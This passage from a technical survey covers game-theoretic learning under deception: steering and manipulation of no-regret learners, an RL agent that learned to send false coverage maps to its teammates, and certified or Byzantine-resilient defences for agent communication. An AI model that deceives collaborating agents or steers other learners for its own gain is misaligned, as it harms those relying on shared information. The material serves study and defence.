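The last term is the usual small error from taking finite steps. It vanishes as δ shrinks, but the middle term does not. Player 2's own estimate has no such middle term, so Player 2 keeps learning its true gradient.

Player 1 ends up with the equivalent of a false belief about which way is better, even though every cost it observes is real. Player 2 has not tampered with player 1's observations or sent it a message.

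One resource from the allocation game that Tang and colleagues simulate makes a simple example, leaving out a small penalty for exceeding capacity. The costs are

- J₁ = x₁² + x₁x₂ − 4x₁
- J₂ = x₂² + x₁x₂ − 6x₂.

Honest learners settle where 2x₁ + x₂ = 4 and x₁ + 2x₂ = 6, which gives x₁ ≈ 0.67 and x₂ ≈ 2.67. In the simulation, player 2 intercepts the signal 75% of the time (Γ = 0.75) and sets c = 0.8. Since ∂J₁/∂x₂ = x₁, player 1's estimate gains 0.6x₁, and its condition becomes 2.6x₁ + x₂ = 4. Play then settles at x₁ ≈ 0.48 and x₂ ≈ 2.76.

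| | Honest exploration | Deceptive exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1's action | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| Player 2's action | 2.67 | 2.76 |
| Player 1's cost | −0.44 | −0.36 |
| Player 2's cost | −7.11 | −7.63 |

Player 1 uses less of the resource than it should, which relieves congestion for player 2. Player 1 could lower its cost to −0.38 just by raising x₁ to 0.62, but its distorted estimate makes its current choice look optimal.

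Tang and colleagues call the new resting point a *deceptive Nash equilibrium*. They prove that, if c is not too large, play converges to its neighbourhood in strongly monotone games, which have a unique equilibrium. The expected squared distance from it after k rounds is at most M/(δ²k) + Rδ², where M and R are constants. The rate is the same as without deception, although a larger c makes the constants worse.

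The deceiver can gain under fairly general conditions. When the deceiver and the victim each have one action dimension and the honest equilibrium is away from the edges of the allowed range, some small value of c, possibly negative, lowers the deceiver's cost if the signal is correlated with the victim's exploration and each agent's cost depends on the other's action. With more dimensions, the shift must also move the victim in a direction that affects the deceiver's cost.

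Of these conditions, the victim can control only the correlation. Tang and colleagues suggest putting the players out of step or masking the victim's exploration, and they tried three versions in simulation:

- The signal reaches the deceiver one round late.
- The victim flips the direction of its exploration with probability 1/2 after the leak.
- The victim draws a completely new direction after the leak.

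All three brought play back close to the honest equilibrium, but the researchers leave an in-depth study of defences to future work. Flipping or redrawing works only if the second random choice stays private. If the deceiver can observe the victim's actual action and respond within the same round, the victim cannot randomise again afterwards.

The standard theorem guarantees that these learners converge to the game's unique Nash equilibrium if the players explore independently. A learner cannot verify that independence from its own actions and costs alone. If the assumption fails, the theorem does not protect the victim. The victim's actions still converge at the usual rate, so convergence does not show that it has learned correctly.

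## Learning rules that cannot be steered

The naive learners that shapers exploited followed their own gradients, a rule that puts no limit on what a partner can gain by changing its behaviour over time. Some other learning rules do limit this gain, by an amount that depends on the learner's regret, which is the difference between what it earned and what it would have earned by playing differently.

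### External regret and swap regret

Suppose a learner plays T rounds. In round t it chooses action aₜ, its opponent chooses cₜ, and the learner receives u(aₜ, cₜ). *External regret* compares the learner's total with that of the best single action:

R_ext = max_b Σₜ [u(b, cₜ) − u(aₜ, cₜ)].

*Swap regret* allows a more selective change. The learner may pick a substitute for each action and use it wherever that action occurred, for example playing Mid in every round in which it played Right and leaving the other rounds alone. If φ(a) is the substitute for a,

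R_swap = max_φ Σₜ [u(φ(aₜ), cₜ) − u(aₜ, cₜ)].

Swap regret is never smaller than external regret, because replacing every action with the same one is one of the allowed substitutions. A rule is *no-regret* if its expected external regret grows more slowly than T against every opponent, so that its average regret per round tends to zero. A rule is *no-swap-regret* if the same holds for its swap regret. Both regret formulas hold the opponent's moves fixed.

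Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, constructed a game in which an opponent can profit from the gap between the two. Each cell lists the opponent's payoff first and the learner's second.

| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Mid | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent plays Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Opponent plays Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

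The opponent wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right, but the learner's best reply to Bottom is Mid. Suppose the learner starts with Left and then always plays the action that would have earned the most so far. The opponent plays Top for ten rounds and then Bottom for ten.

| Rounds | Opponent | Learner | Learner's total | Total if it had played Mid | Opponent's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
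| 1–10 | Top | Left | 1 | −10 | 0 |
| 11 | Bottom | Left | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 12–20 | Bottom | Right | 0 | 9 | 18 |
| All | | | 0 | 0 | 18 |

The learner earned 0. Always playing Mid or always playing Right would also have earned 0, and always playing Left would have earned −9, so its external regret is zero. But if it had played Mid in the nine rounds when it played Right, it would have earned 9 more, so its swap regret is 9.

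### How the opponent profits, and how to stop it

Mid's record is so bad after the first ten rounds that it takes the whole second half to recover. Left loses its small lead after one round of Bottom, and the learner then settles on Right, which is what the opponent wants. The opponent averages 0.9 per round.

The opponent could not have earned this with a fixed strategy. If it plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Mid, and the opponent loses 2 per round. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, it averages at most 0 whatever the learner does. The *Stackelberg value* V is the best payoff an opponent can get by committing to one mixed strategy when the learner plays a best reply, and in this game V = 0.

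A learner that always plays the best action so far is a simplification. Common no-regret rules, such as multiplicative weights, randomise, so an opponent cannot predict each move exactly. But they are *mean-based*, meaning they rarely play an action whose total payoff so far is well below the best action's. Deng and colleagues prove that the same switch from Top to Bottom works against every mean-based rule. In their version, the payoff of 0.1 shrinks as the game gets longer, and the opponent's average payoff approaches 1.

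Against a no-swap-regret learner, the opponent loses this profit and averages at most 0 in the long run. Mid earns the learner 1 more than Right when the opponent plays Bottom, and 1 less when the opponent plays Top. Across the rounds in which the learner plays Right, the opponent can therefore play Bottom at most about half the time, or the learner would regret not having played Mid. The opponent then averages at most 0 in those rounds. It gets 0 whenever the learner plays Left and −2 whenever the learner plays Mid.

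The general proof groups the rounds in the same way. Over the rounds in which the learner plays action b, the opponent's moves average to a mixed strategy. If the learner has no swap regret, b is a best reply to that mixed strategy, except in a vanishing share of rounds. The opponent's average payoff is then at most V in each group, and therefore over the whole game.

Blum and Mansour showed how to build such a learner out of ordinary no-regret rules. The learner runs one rule for each of its actions, and the rule for action a recommends what to play in place of a. The learner plays a mixed strategy x that satisfies x = xQ, where Q(a, b) is the probability that the rule for a recommends b, so following every recommendation would leave the mixture unchanged. The rule for a learns from each round in proportion to x(a), the probability of playing a. In the game above, the learner mostly plays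 Left in the rounds of Top, so the rule for Right would learn little from them. It would learn mainly from the rounds of Bottom and soon recommend Mid.

### What non-manipulability promises

A learning rule is *non-manipulable* if an opponent can do as well with a fixed mixed strategy as with any strategy that changes over time, up to an error that vanishes as the game gets longer. The condition must hold for every payoff function the opponent might have, so the learner doesn't need to know what the opponent wants.

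A non-manipulable rule can still perform badly. An agent that always cooperates cannot be steered, because it never reacts to anything, but an opponent that always defects exploits it in every round. Researchers therefore look for rules that are both non-manipulable and no-regret. With one learner and one opponent, these are exactly the no-swap-regret rules, as Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026) recount in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*.

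With only two actions, every no-regret rule is also a no-swap-regret rule. Swap regret adds only one substitution to those covered by external regret, which is exchanging the two actions. The gain from that exchange is the gain from always playing the first action plus the gain from always playing the second, and under a no-regret rule neither can grow in proportion to the number of rounds T. Any no-regret learner is therefore non-manipulable in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The naive learners that M-FOS exploited did not meet the no-regret condition, since constant defection would have earned them at least 0.14 more per round.

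Non-manipulability limits how much the opponent can gain by steering the learner, but it does not limit the learner's loss. In the game of Deng and colleagues, the steered learner earns its minimax value of 0, and it would earn the same by playing Right against an opponent committed to its own best fixed strategy. Vanishing external regret guarantees the learner at least its minimax value in the long run, because some fixed action always earns at least that much against the opponent's average play. This guarantee is a long-run counterpart of epsilon-safety.

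The opponent can still bully a no-regret learner. Deng and colleagues prove that the opponent can get arbitrarily close to V against any no-regret learner that has no weakly dominated action (one that some alternative always matches or beats). In DiGiovanni and Tewari's game of Chicken, a learner that always yields to a bully has no regret, because insisting too would have earned it less.

### Several learners at once

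Collina and colleagues extend the question to a group of learners facing one strategic opponent. Their example is an online marketplace where each seller uses its own pricing algorithm. The marketplace's owner sees all the data and sets the rules. If the sellers could share secret random numbers, they could act as a single learner, and the two-player result would apply. But competitors may not trust one another, and regulation often restricts what they can share.

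Giving each seller its own no-swap-regret rule is not enough to prevent steering. Collina and colleagues prove this with a game in which two learners and an opponent each choose 0 or 1. Each learner earns 1 for matching the opponent, and the opponent earns 1 when the learners disagree. Both learners use Blum and Mansour's method and see the same history, so they always have the same probability p of playing 1. They disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1/2.

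If the opponent alternates 0, 1, 0, 1, the counts of 0s and 1s never differ by more than one. Both learners stay close to p = 1/2, and the opponent earns about 1/2 per round. If it instead chooses at random with fixed probabilities, one number will come up more often by chance. Both learners then lean towards that number and disagree less often. The opponent therefore does better with a changing pattern than with any fixed mixture.

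The proved difference is only about 0.00001 per round. A rough calculation from the learners' update formula gives a difference closer to 0.015 for an opponent that tosses a fair coin. The example disproves the general claim that separate rules are enough, but it doesn't show that a marketplace owner could take much this way.

Collina and colleagues also construct rules that are safe for the whole group. They start with the outcomes they want to allow, in which the opponent plays some mixed strategy and the learners play a Nash equilibrium of the game they face when that strategy is fixed. No learner has swap regret in such an outcome, or in any average of several. The opponent's payoff from an average cannot exceed its payoff from the best single outcome in it, so if the opponent can reach that best outcome with a fixed strategy, it gains nothing by changing its strategy.

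To keep play close to these outcomes, the learners maintain a shared record of how far actual play has strayed from them. In each round they do the following:

1. They imagine an opponent that wants to push play further in the direction in which it has already strayed.
2. They compute a Nash equilibrium of the game between themselves and this imaginary opponent, and each plays its own part of it.
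3. They observe the real opponent's action and update the record.

The real opponent cannot push play further in that direction than the imaginary one would, so the errors do not build up. After T rounds, average play is within √(2/T) of the allowed set, which is 0.01 after 20,000 rounds. A further step lets a fixed strategy reach every allowed outcome.

The proof assumes that the opponent cannot see the learners' random draws before it acts, though it may see their probabilities. A leak like the one in the deceptive bandit problem would break this assumption. The learners must also know one another's payoff functions and follow the same protocol. Each learner can check the others by comparing its own payoffs with those the protocol predicts. If the gap becomes too large, the learner switches permanently to an ordinary no-swap-regret rule. This preserves its regret guarantee, but the group's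 joint guarantee depends on every learner following the protocol.

A learner that lied about its payoffs at the start and then followed the protocol would pass this check. The others would still play best replies under their own payoffs, so they would have no swap regret, but the liar could influence which equilibrium the group plays.

### Why joint safety is hard to compute

The protocol requires a Nash equilibrium in every round, and Collina and colleagues show that no general method can avoid this difficulty. They add an opponent to any two-player game. For each action of each player, the opponent can place a bet that pays what that player would have gained by switching to that action. The opponent can also decline to bet and get 0.

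If the two players cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma used so far, the opponent bets that one of them should have defected and earns the 1/4 that defecting would have added. If they play a Nash equilibrium, no bet makes a profit. No fixed betting strategy makes a profit against learners without external regret either, so jointly non-manipulable learners must keep the opponent's average earnings close to 0. Their strategies must then be close to a Nash equilibrium in most rounds. Anyone with fast learners of this kind could therefore run them on any two-player game, pick a round at random, and have at least an even chance of finding an approximate equilibrium. Repeating this would make success almost certain.

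Computer scientists believe there is no fast way to find equilibria. The task belongs to PPAD, a class of problems that always have a solution, though it may be very hard to find. In the standard example, End-of-Line, a short program describes an enormous graph made of separate paths and loops. Given one end of a path, the task is to find another end. Finding an accurate equilibrium of a two-player game is as hard as any problem in PPAD. The hardness result therefore assumes that no randomised algorithm can solve every PPAD problem in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

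This conjecture is still open. A proof would also establish that P ≠ NP, and the Computational Complexity blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (3 December 2026) describes P versus NP as the biggest open problem in mathematics. Algorithms for finding equilibria are also far from refuting the conjecture. *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li, 2026) gives a polynomial-time method that finds strategies from which neither player can gain more than about 0.31 by switching. With payoffs between 0 and 1, this standard is so loose that even mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma meets it, since each player could gain only 1/4 by defecting.

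An algorithm discussed in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a related conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (2026) bases its hardness results on a similar hypothesis about the End-of-Line problem. That hypothesis is also false, because the conditions for a solution to End-of-Line can be written as a 3-SAT formula of about the same size. The refutation does not affect Collina and colleagues' result, which needs a much weaker assumption, because an algorithm can be faster than exponential and still much slower than polynomial.

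Even if the conjecture is true, it rules out only a fast method that works for every game. A group can easily compute equilibria in games with few players and actions. Collina and colleagues also cite efficient non-manipulable rules for repeated single-item auctions, which exploit the structure of the auction.

### Low regret without cooperation

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a learner's external regret is 1/4 for each round it cooperates, since defecting always yields 1/4 more. A no-regret learner must therefore defect in almost every round, even against a partner that would have rewarded cooperation. Over 100 rounds, two agents playing tit-for-tat each earn 75 and have a regret of 25, while two constant defectors each earn 25 and have no regret.

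The formula is flawed because it holds the partner's moves fixed. By this measure, a tit-for-tat player should have defected 100 times against a partner that kept cooperating, but a real tit-for-tat partner would have stopped cooperating after one round. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* therefore uses *adaptive regret*, which compares the agent's long-run average payoff with what it would have earned by following another strategy from the start, with the partner reacting to that strategy.

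No learning rule can keep adaptive regret at zero against every partner. A partner that never forgives a defection is enough to rule this out, but the impossibility theorem also covers *open-ended* partners, with whom no mistake has a permanent effect. If the agent commits to one action from any point on against such a partner, its long-run average reward is the same whatever happened before.

The proof uses a game in which both players choose a number from 1 to N, and the agent earns 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. The partner's behaviour settles only after the agent has stuck to one number for long enough, and the partner keeps increasing the time required. An agent that keeps exploring never stays with a number long enough to learn its value, and one that stops exploring may commit to the wrong number. For any learning rule, some open-ended partner causes a regret of almost ½((N − 2)/N)².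 This is about 0.06 with three numbers and 0.32 with ten, and it approaches 0.5 as N grows.

A learner can avoid this regret if its partner is *flexible*, meaning that a fixed number of rounds is always enough to estimate how well an action will do. Some ordinary learning rules are not flexible. In *fictitious play*, for example, a player chooses the best reply to the average of the other player's past moves. If an agent switches to a new action after playing another for 1,000 rounds, a partner using fictitious play may take another 1,000 rounds to adapt. An agent that stopped trying the new action after 500 rounds would wrongly conclude that it was bad, even though nobody had tried to deceive the agent.

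*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* studies when low regret is possible against opponents who react. Its measure, repeated policy regret, accounts for how opponents would have responded to an alternative strategy. Two agents playing tit-for-tat have low regret by this measure. The paper proves that low regret is possible only if the alternative strategy does not change too much over time and neither it nor the opponents' strategies depend on arbitrary details of the whole history.

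The paper assumes that memory fades exponentially. If two histories share their last L rounds, the probability of any action after one is at most 1/(1 − γ^(L+1)) times its probability after the other, where γ is less than 1. Strict tit-for-tat violates this condition for every γ, because it cooperates with probability 1 after some histories and 0 after others.

One of the paper's efficient algorithms minimises a weaker form of regret that considers changes to one round at a time. With two players, the algorithm's theorem holds only if γ is at most 1/8, so an agent that cooperates with probability p after its partner cooperates must cooperate with probability at least 7p/8 after its partner defects. The difference is at most 1/8, which is less than the 1/3 needed to teach a naive partner to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so agents that look back one round cannot reciprocate strongly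 enough under this theorem. The paper's experiment used the Stag Hunt, where mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium, and minimising the weaker regret helped players reach it.

Another algorithm minimises repeated policy regret directly and allows stronger reciprocity, but it assumes that the opponents' strategies change slowly overall. This assumption allows a deceiver to switch abruptly once, but it excludes continual switching, such as M-FOS's alternation between extortion and defection. The algorithm must also track every possible recent history. Two players with two actions each have four possible outcomes per round, which gives about a million possible histories of ten rounds.

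### False statements without regret

A learner can have no regret while acting on many false statements. Suppose an agent in Cleanup cannot see the aquifer and relies on a neighbour's alarms that waste is high. Each time the agent cleans, it loses 1 point of reward, and it gains 3 if the alarm was true. If 11 out of 30 alarms are true, answering all of them earns 33 − 30 = 3, and ignoring them all earns 0. The agent therefore has no regret about answering every alarm, although 19 were false.

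The neighbour can do this without changing its behaviour over time, by raising the alarm whenever the waste is high and raising false alarms at a constant rate the rest of the time. Non-manipulability allows this because it rules out only the extra profit from changing strategy. The lying is still limited, because a no-regret learner would come to ignore the alarms if fewer than a third of them were true.

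Forged rewards are harder to defend against. If the neighbour adds a fake reward of 2 whenever the agent cleans, cleaning looks worthwhile even when every alarm is false. The agent's measured regret is zero, but the agent loses 1 in true reward each time it cleans.

### From payoff tables to neural networks

These guarantees apply to games with a short list of actions and a payoff for each combination. After each round, a learner that sees its opponent's move can look up what every other action would have earned. Even with this information, reaching low regret takes many rounds. In the matching game of Collina and colleagues, each learner's expected swap regret over T rounds is proved to be at most 4√T, so it takes 160,000 rounds to guarantee an average of at most 0.01 per round.

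In reinforcement learning, an agent chooses a policy, and the number of possible policies grows exponentially with the number of situations the agent can distinguish. With four actions in each of ten situations, there are 4¹⁰ deterministic policies, or about a million. Treating each policy as a separate action in Blum and Mansour's method would require a table with about a trillion entries. An agent in Harvest encounters far more than ten situations.

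The agent also can't observe what another policy would have earned. If it had picked fewer apples, more would have regrown, and its neighbours would have seen a different field and moved differently. External and swap regret assume the neighbours' moves would have stayed the same, so they evaluate the other policy in a game that could never have happened.

Collina and colleagues describe results that extend beyond payoff tables to polytope games, in which each player's strategy is a point in a many-sided convex shape. In these games, profile swap regret plays the role of swap regret, and efficient algorithms can minimise it. But a neural network's expected return is not a simple function of its parameters, so learning can fail in ways that do not occur in polytope games.

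*Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria* (Piliouras, 2026) gives an example of a zero-sum game with only quadratic payoffs. Its local equilibria, at which no player can improve by a small change, form a loop and one separate point. No continuous, deterministic learning process that stays put at every local equilibrium can converge stably to this set from all starting points. The theorem leaves open whether randomised learners, or learners that aim for only some of the equilibria, could converge stably.

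## Acting safely on messages that may be false

A no-regret learner stops responding to alarms that are false too often, but only after responding to them has caused it losses. An agent that receives messages from several neighbours can limit its losses sooner by comparing the messages before it acts.

Cooperating agents share observations because each sees only part of the environment. Messages also help with the instability that arises when all agents learn at once, according to Wittner (2026) in *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of 29 publications. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*, tested whether messages help in FoodCollector, a game where nine agents with short-range sensors each look for food of their own colour. An agent that spots another agent's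 food sends that agent its own position and the distance to the food. Agents that received these messages earned much more reward than agents without them.

The more an agent relies on messages, the more a false one can harm it. Suppose an agent heads for the average of the positions that eight others report. If one report is wrong by 800 metres, the destination moves by 100 metres. If all the agents follow this rule, one sender can change where the whole team goes.

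### How one liar redirected a team

*The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Blumenkamp and Prorok, 2020) showed that an agent can learn to deceive others without being instructed to. In the paper's coverage task, six agents explore a grid, and each earns reward for entering cells that no agent has visited. In its path planning task, 16 agents try to reach their own goals without blocking one another. Nearby agents exchange lists of numbers, and training determines what these numbers mean.

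Blumenkamp and Prorok first trained a cooperative team. They then replaced one member with a selfish agent, which learned to maximise its own reward while the others' policies stayed fixed. Finally, they retrained the others. The table gives average returns per agent.

| | Coverage: teammates | Coverage: selfish agent | Path planning: teammates | Path planning: selfish agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
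| Fully cooperative team | 67.1 | – | 29.1 | – |
| Selfish agent cannot send messages | 58.6 | 45.5 | 28.0 | 17.8 |
| Selfish agent can send messages | 45.6 | 103.7 | 8.9 | 37.7 |
| After the teammates retrain | 60.8 | 32.9 | 27.1 | 5.6 |

In the coverage task, sending messages more than doubled the selfish agent's return. Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a separate network to translate the messages back into maps. The cooperative agents' maps were accurate, but the selfish agent's misrepresented which cells it had covered. The false maps also distorted its teammates' estimates of what the team had covered, so this is deception even under a definition based on beliefs.

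The selfish agent's lies mostly redistributed reward in the coverage task, where the group's total fell only from about 339 to 332. In path planning, the lies reduced the total much more, because the selfish agent gained about 20 while its 15 teammates together lost about 287. When the agents did not compete for anything, the selfish agent's messages did not affect performance.

Retraining left the liar worse off than if it had never sent a message. However, the liar did not get another chance to adapt, and Blumenkamp and Prorok leave training both sides together to future work.

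### Defences that learn from attacks

Retraining against a known liar is a simple form of *adversarial training*, in which designers alternately train an attacker and the agent it attacks. Sun and colleagues tried adversarial training in FoodCollector with attackers that could replace two of the eight messages an agent receives. The resulting agents were no more robust than undefended ones. Sun and colleagues suggest that the agents could not adapt because the changes were large and could come from any of the senders. Adversarial training has worked better against small changes to an input, but a liar can make large ones, such as reversing a sentence's meaning by replacing one word.

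Another approach is to filter the messages. Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, trained a two-stage filter. A detector estimates the probability that each message is malicious, and a second network tries to reconstruct what the sender would have said honestly in place of the suspicious ones. The training data include labels showing which messages an attacker altered.

Xue and colleagues warn that the filter can quickly become less effective once attackers know about it and adjust. They therefore treat attack and defence as a zero-sum game. They start with a few attackers and a few filters and compute an equilibrium mixture for each side. They then train a new attacker against the mixture of filters and a new filter against the mixture of attackers, and repeat the process. This improves the filter's worst result against the attackers found during training but, as with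 LOLA, a different search might find a stronger attacker.

A *certified* defence instead comes with a guarantee against every attack within its threat model.

### Voting over subsets of messages

Sun and colleagues proposed such a defence, the Ablated Message Ensemble (AME). With N agents, each receives N − 1 messages per step. The attacker may replace up to C of them with any content, where C < (N − 1)/2, so honest messages are always in the majority. The attacker may know the agent's policy, and the agent does not know which messages are false. The agents train without an attacker.

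1. During training, the agent draws k of its messages at random at each step and acts on those and its own observations. Any standard learning algorithm can train this policy.
2. At run time, the agent forms every possible subset of k messages and works out what the trained policy would do with each.
3. If the actions are discrete, such as moving north or west, it takes the one that the most subsets recommend. If they are continuous, such as a speed, it takes the median. For an action with several coordinates, it takes the median of each.

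A subset is clean if all its messages are true. If an agent in FoodCollector receives eight messages and two are false, the number of clean subsets of k messages is the number of ways to choose k messages from the six true ones.

| k | Subsets | Clean | Tainted | Votes the winning action needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 28 | 15 | 13 | 14 |
| 3 | 56 | 20 | 36 | 37 |

The theorem for continuous actions requires more than half of the subsets to be clean:

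(N − 1 − C choose k) > ½ (N − 1 choose k).

This holds for k = 2, since 15 is more than 14, but fails for k = 3, since 20 is less than 28. When it holds, each coordinate of the chosen action lies between the lowest and highest values that clean subsets recommend. Suppose the clean pairs recommend speeds between 40 and 50 mph, and the liars get all 13 tainted pairs to recommend 90. When the 28 recommendations are sorted from lowest to highest, the 14th and 15th are both clean, so the median is at most 50. With k = 3, the two middle recommendations are both 90, so the median is 90.

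For discrete actions, the winning action must have more votes than there are tainted subsets, so that at least one clean subset must have recommended it. An agent that knows an upper limit on C can check this condition at every step by counting the votes. It is not enough for most subsets to be clean. If the 15 clean pairs split 8 to 7 between north and east, the liars can win with 13 votes for south. The agent would detect the problem when it counted the votes, because the winning action needs at least 14.

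### How much the certificates promise

The discrete theorem guarantees that some clean subset supports the chosen action, but that action may still be a poor choice. Suppose 12 clean pairs recommend north and three recommend west, perhaps because those three lack a useful message. If the liars get all 13 tainted pairs to recommend west, west wins by 16 votes to 12. The theorem's condition holds, but the liars have overridden the recommendation of four-fifths of the clean pairs.

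The guarantee on returns has the same weakness. If the condition holds at every step, the agent's return under attack is no lower than the lowest return the trained policy could get from random subsets of true messages. That lowest return could come from drawing the least helpful subset at every step, which in FoodCollector could mean the agent never receives a message giving its food's location.

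With continuous actions, an action between two good ones may be bad. If some clean subsets recommend steering left around an obstacle and others recommend steering right, the median may lead straight into it. Sun and colleagues therefore bound the loss by how much actions within the clean range can differ in their effects:

return under attack ≥ return without attack − (ε_R + γV_max ε_P)/(1 − γ).

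Here the return without attack is the trained policy's return with random subsets. ε_R is the largest difference in immediate reward between two actions in the range, ε_P is the largest difference in the probabilities of the next state, summed over all states, and V_max is the largest possible return in absolute value. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, V_max can be 100. If ε_R and ε_P are both 0.01, the permitted loss is also 100, so the bound guarantees nothing. Limiting the loss to 10 would require both to be about 0.001. The bound is useful only where true messages lead to almost the same action or where small differences in action have little effect on the reward and the next state.

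The limit of "fewer than half" holds only for k = 1, where each vote uses a single message. With many senders, the share of false messages must stay below about 29% for k = 2 and about 21% for k = 3. A larger k lets the policy combine more facts, but it also puts each false message in more subsets.

An agent that could first discard some of the false messages could use a larger k. With 29 messages, three of them false, the largest permitted k is 5, but discarding one false message raises it to 8. Sun and colleagues suggest a way to detect false messages but do not prove that it works. *BARD-MARL* (Murimi, 2026) tests a detector of faulty or hostile agents in experiments but also gives no proof.

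### Tests against learned attackers

Sun and colleagues compared AME with undefended agents and adversarial training in three environments. In FoodCollector, each agent loses 0.5 reward per step until it has eaten all its food, and 1 more whenever it touches poison, so an agent that never finishes loses at least 100 over the 200 steps. In InventoryManager, ten distributors restock three products and tell one another what their customers have ordered. In the third environment, nine agents each see small patches of a handwritten digit and exchange learned messages to identify it.

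Some attackers followed fixed rules, such as sending random extreme values or reporting the most popular product as the least popular. Others used reinforcement learning to minimise the victim's reward. AME used k = 2, a setting the theory covers for up to two attackers in each environment.

Attacks sharply reduced the rewards of undefended and adversarially trained agents, sometimes to below those of agents that ignored all messages. AME earned about the same reward with one or two attackers as with none. With three attackers, only 10 of FoodCollector's 28 message pairs are clean, so the continuous guarantee no longer applies, but AME still outperformed the other methods. In the digit task, AME performed well even when six of the eight messages were random, probably because random messages rarely agree on the same wrong action.

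Consulting every subset of messages can take a lot of computation when there are many agents, so Sun and colleagues also tested smaller random samples. In FoodCollector with two attackers, an agent that consulted one random pair of messages per step still earned much more reward than an undefended agent. A random pair includes neither attacker's message 54% of the time, so some of AME's advantage may come from using fewer messages rather than from the vote.

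With small samples, the guarantee holds only with a certain probability at each step. For continuous actions, consulting five of the 28 pairs gives a probability of about 57%. Even at 99% per step, the guarantee has only a 13% chance of holding throughout a 200-step episode. Sun and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier method from image classification, and it applies equally to this version of their own method.

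### A deceptive majority and a single witness

Sun and colleagues assume an honest majority because each channel takes effort to hack. This is reasonable for an outside attacker, but self-interested agents in a social dilemma may all have the same reason to lie. In Cleanup, seven agents in the apple field could each falsely report high waste without coordinating, and an eighth would receive seven matching messages.

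*Robust Multi-agent Communication via Multi-view Message Certification* (2023) argues against the assumption that an attacker can reach only a limited number of channels, and trains agents to obtain guaranteed lower bounds without it. Any such method must restrict the attacker in another way, such as by limiting how far each message can change. If an attacker could change every message arbitrarily, the messages would carry no information, and the only safe policy would be to ignore them.

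Voting also works only if several senders know the same thing. If only one of eight agents has seen the food, its message appears in seven of the 28 pairs, too few to supply the 14 votes the certificate needs, so a true report may lose to the guesses of agents that saw nothing. When only one agent can see the aquifer, the others cannot tell whether its alarm is true by comparing messages, and they would need some way to give it an incentive to be honest.

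### False messages during training

AME's policy learns from true messages, so agents that lie during training could shape it before any vote takes place. Researchers study this problem as *Byzantine* attacks, in which a faulty or hostile part of a system can behave in any way.

*Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and Panagou, 2026) considers agents that learn to maximise their average reward, although each sees only its own. Each agent estimates the team's average reward and the value of each state, updates these estimates from its own experience, and then averages them with its neighbours' estimates.

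Many earlier defences drop the most extreme values before averaging, but a liar can stay within the accepted range. Suppose four honest agents send 3, 4, 5 and 6, a fifth agent lies, and the receiving agent drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. If the liar sends 6, the average is 5, and if it sends 3, the average is 4. The liar can move the average by 1 without sending an unusual number, so these methods guarantee only that learning ends near the honest result.

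Lee and Panagou remove this error by having agents pass on their neighbours' messages as well as their own. If four agents can all reach one another, each agent's message reaches every other agent by three routes, one direct and two through the remaining agents. The recipient accepts a message only if at least two copies are identical. If an attacker can corrupt only one transmission per step, at least two copies are always true, so the recipient accepts the true message and never a forgery.

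In general, if the attacker can corrupt F transmissions per step, any two agents must share either at least r routes, where r > 2F, or at most r − 2F − 1. The pairs with at least r routes must also link the whole network. A recipient accepts a message once it has received r − F identical copies. Recipients then discard every forgery, and Lee and Panagou prove that learning converges with probability 1 to the same result as without an attack. The proof requires the agents' estimates to be linear functions of fixed features, though they also tried the method with nonlinear estimates on robots that had to move in formation.

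The theorem assumes that all agents are honest and that attackers corrupt only the links between them. If an agent tells everyone the same lie, identical copies arrive by every route and the recipients accept it. Lee and Panagou chose the weaker threat of corrupted links because earlier work had shown that learning the best policies is generally impossible with Byzantine agents. One reason may be that rewards are private in their setting, so an agent that pretends to have a different reward function looks exactly like an honest agent that has it.

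### Teammates that act against the plan

A compromised agent can also do harm through its actions, and no message filter can undo that harm. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (Sun and Wang, 2026) studies a central learner that plans an action for every agent. A fixed group of compromised agents, unknown to the learner, sees each plan and may replace its own actions. The learner sees the true rewards and resulting states, but not the actions the compromised agents took.

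Let v* be the best return that any policy can guarantee against the worst sabotage. Sun and Wang call the total shortfall of the learner's policies from this standard, each judged by its own worst case, the *security regret*. It has two parts:

security regret = return regret + response gap.

The return regret is how far the learner's actual expected returns fall below v*. The response gap measures how much more harm the saboteurs could have done.

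Sun and Wang's algorithm keeps the expected return regret over K episodes to the order of H²S√(AK), ignoring logarithmic factors, where H is the length of an episode, S the number of states and A the number of joint actions. The bound relies on a subroutine that approximately solves a decision problem in each episode, but it assumes nothing about how the saboteurs behave. The learner's average return per episode therefore falls below v* by at most an amount that shrinks towards zero as K grows, even if the learner never identifies the saboteurs.

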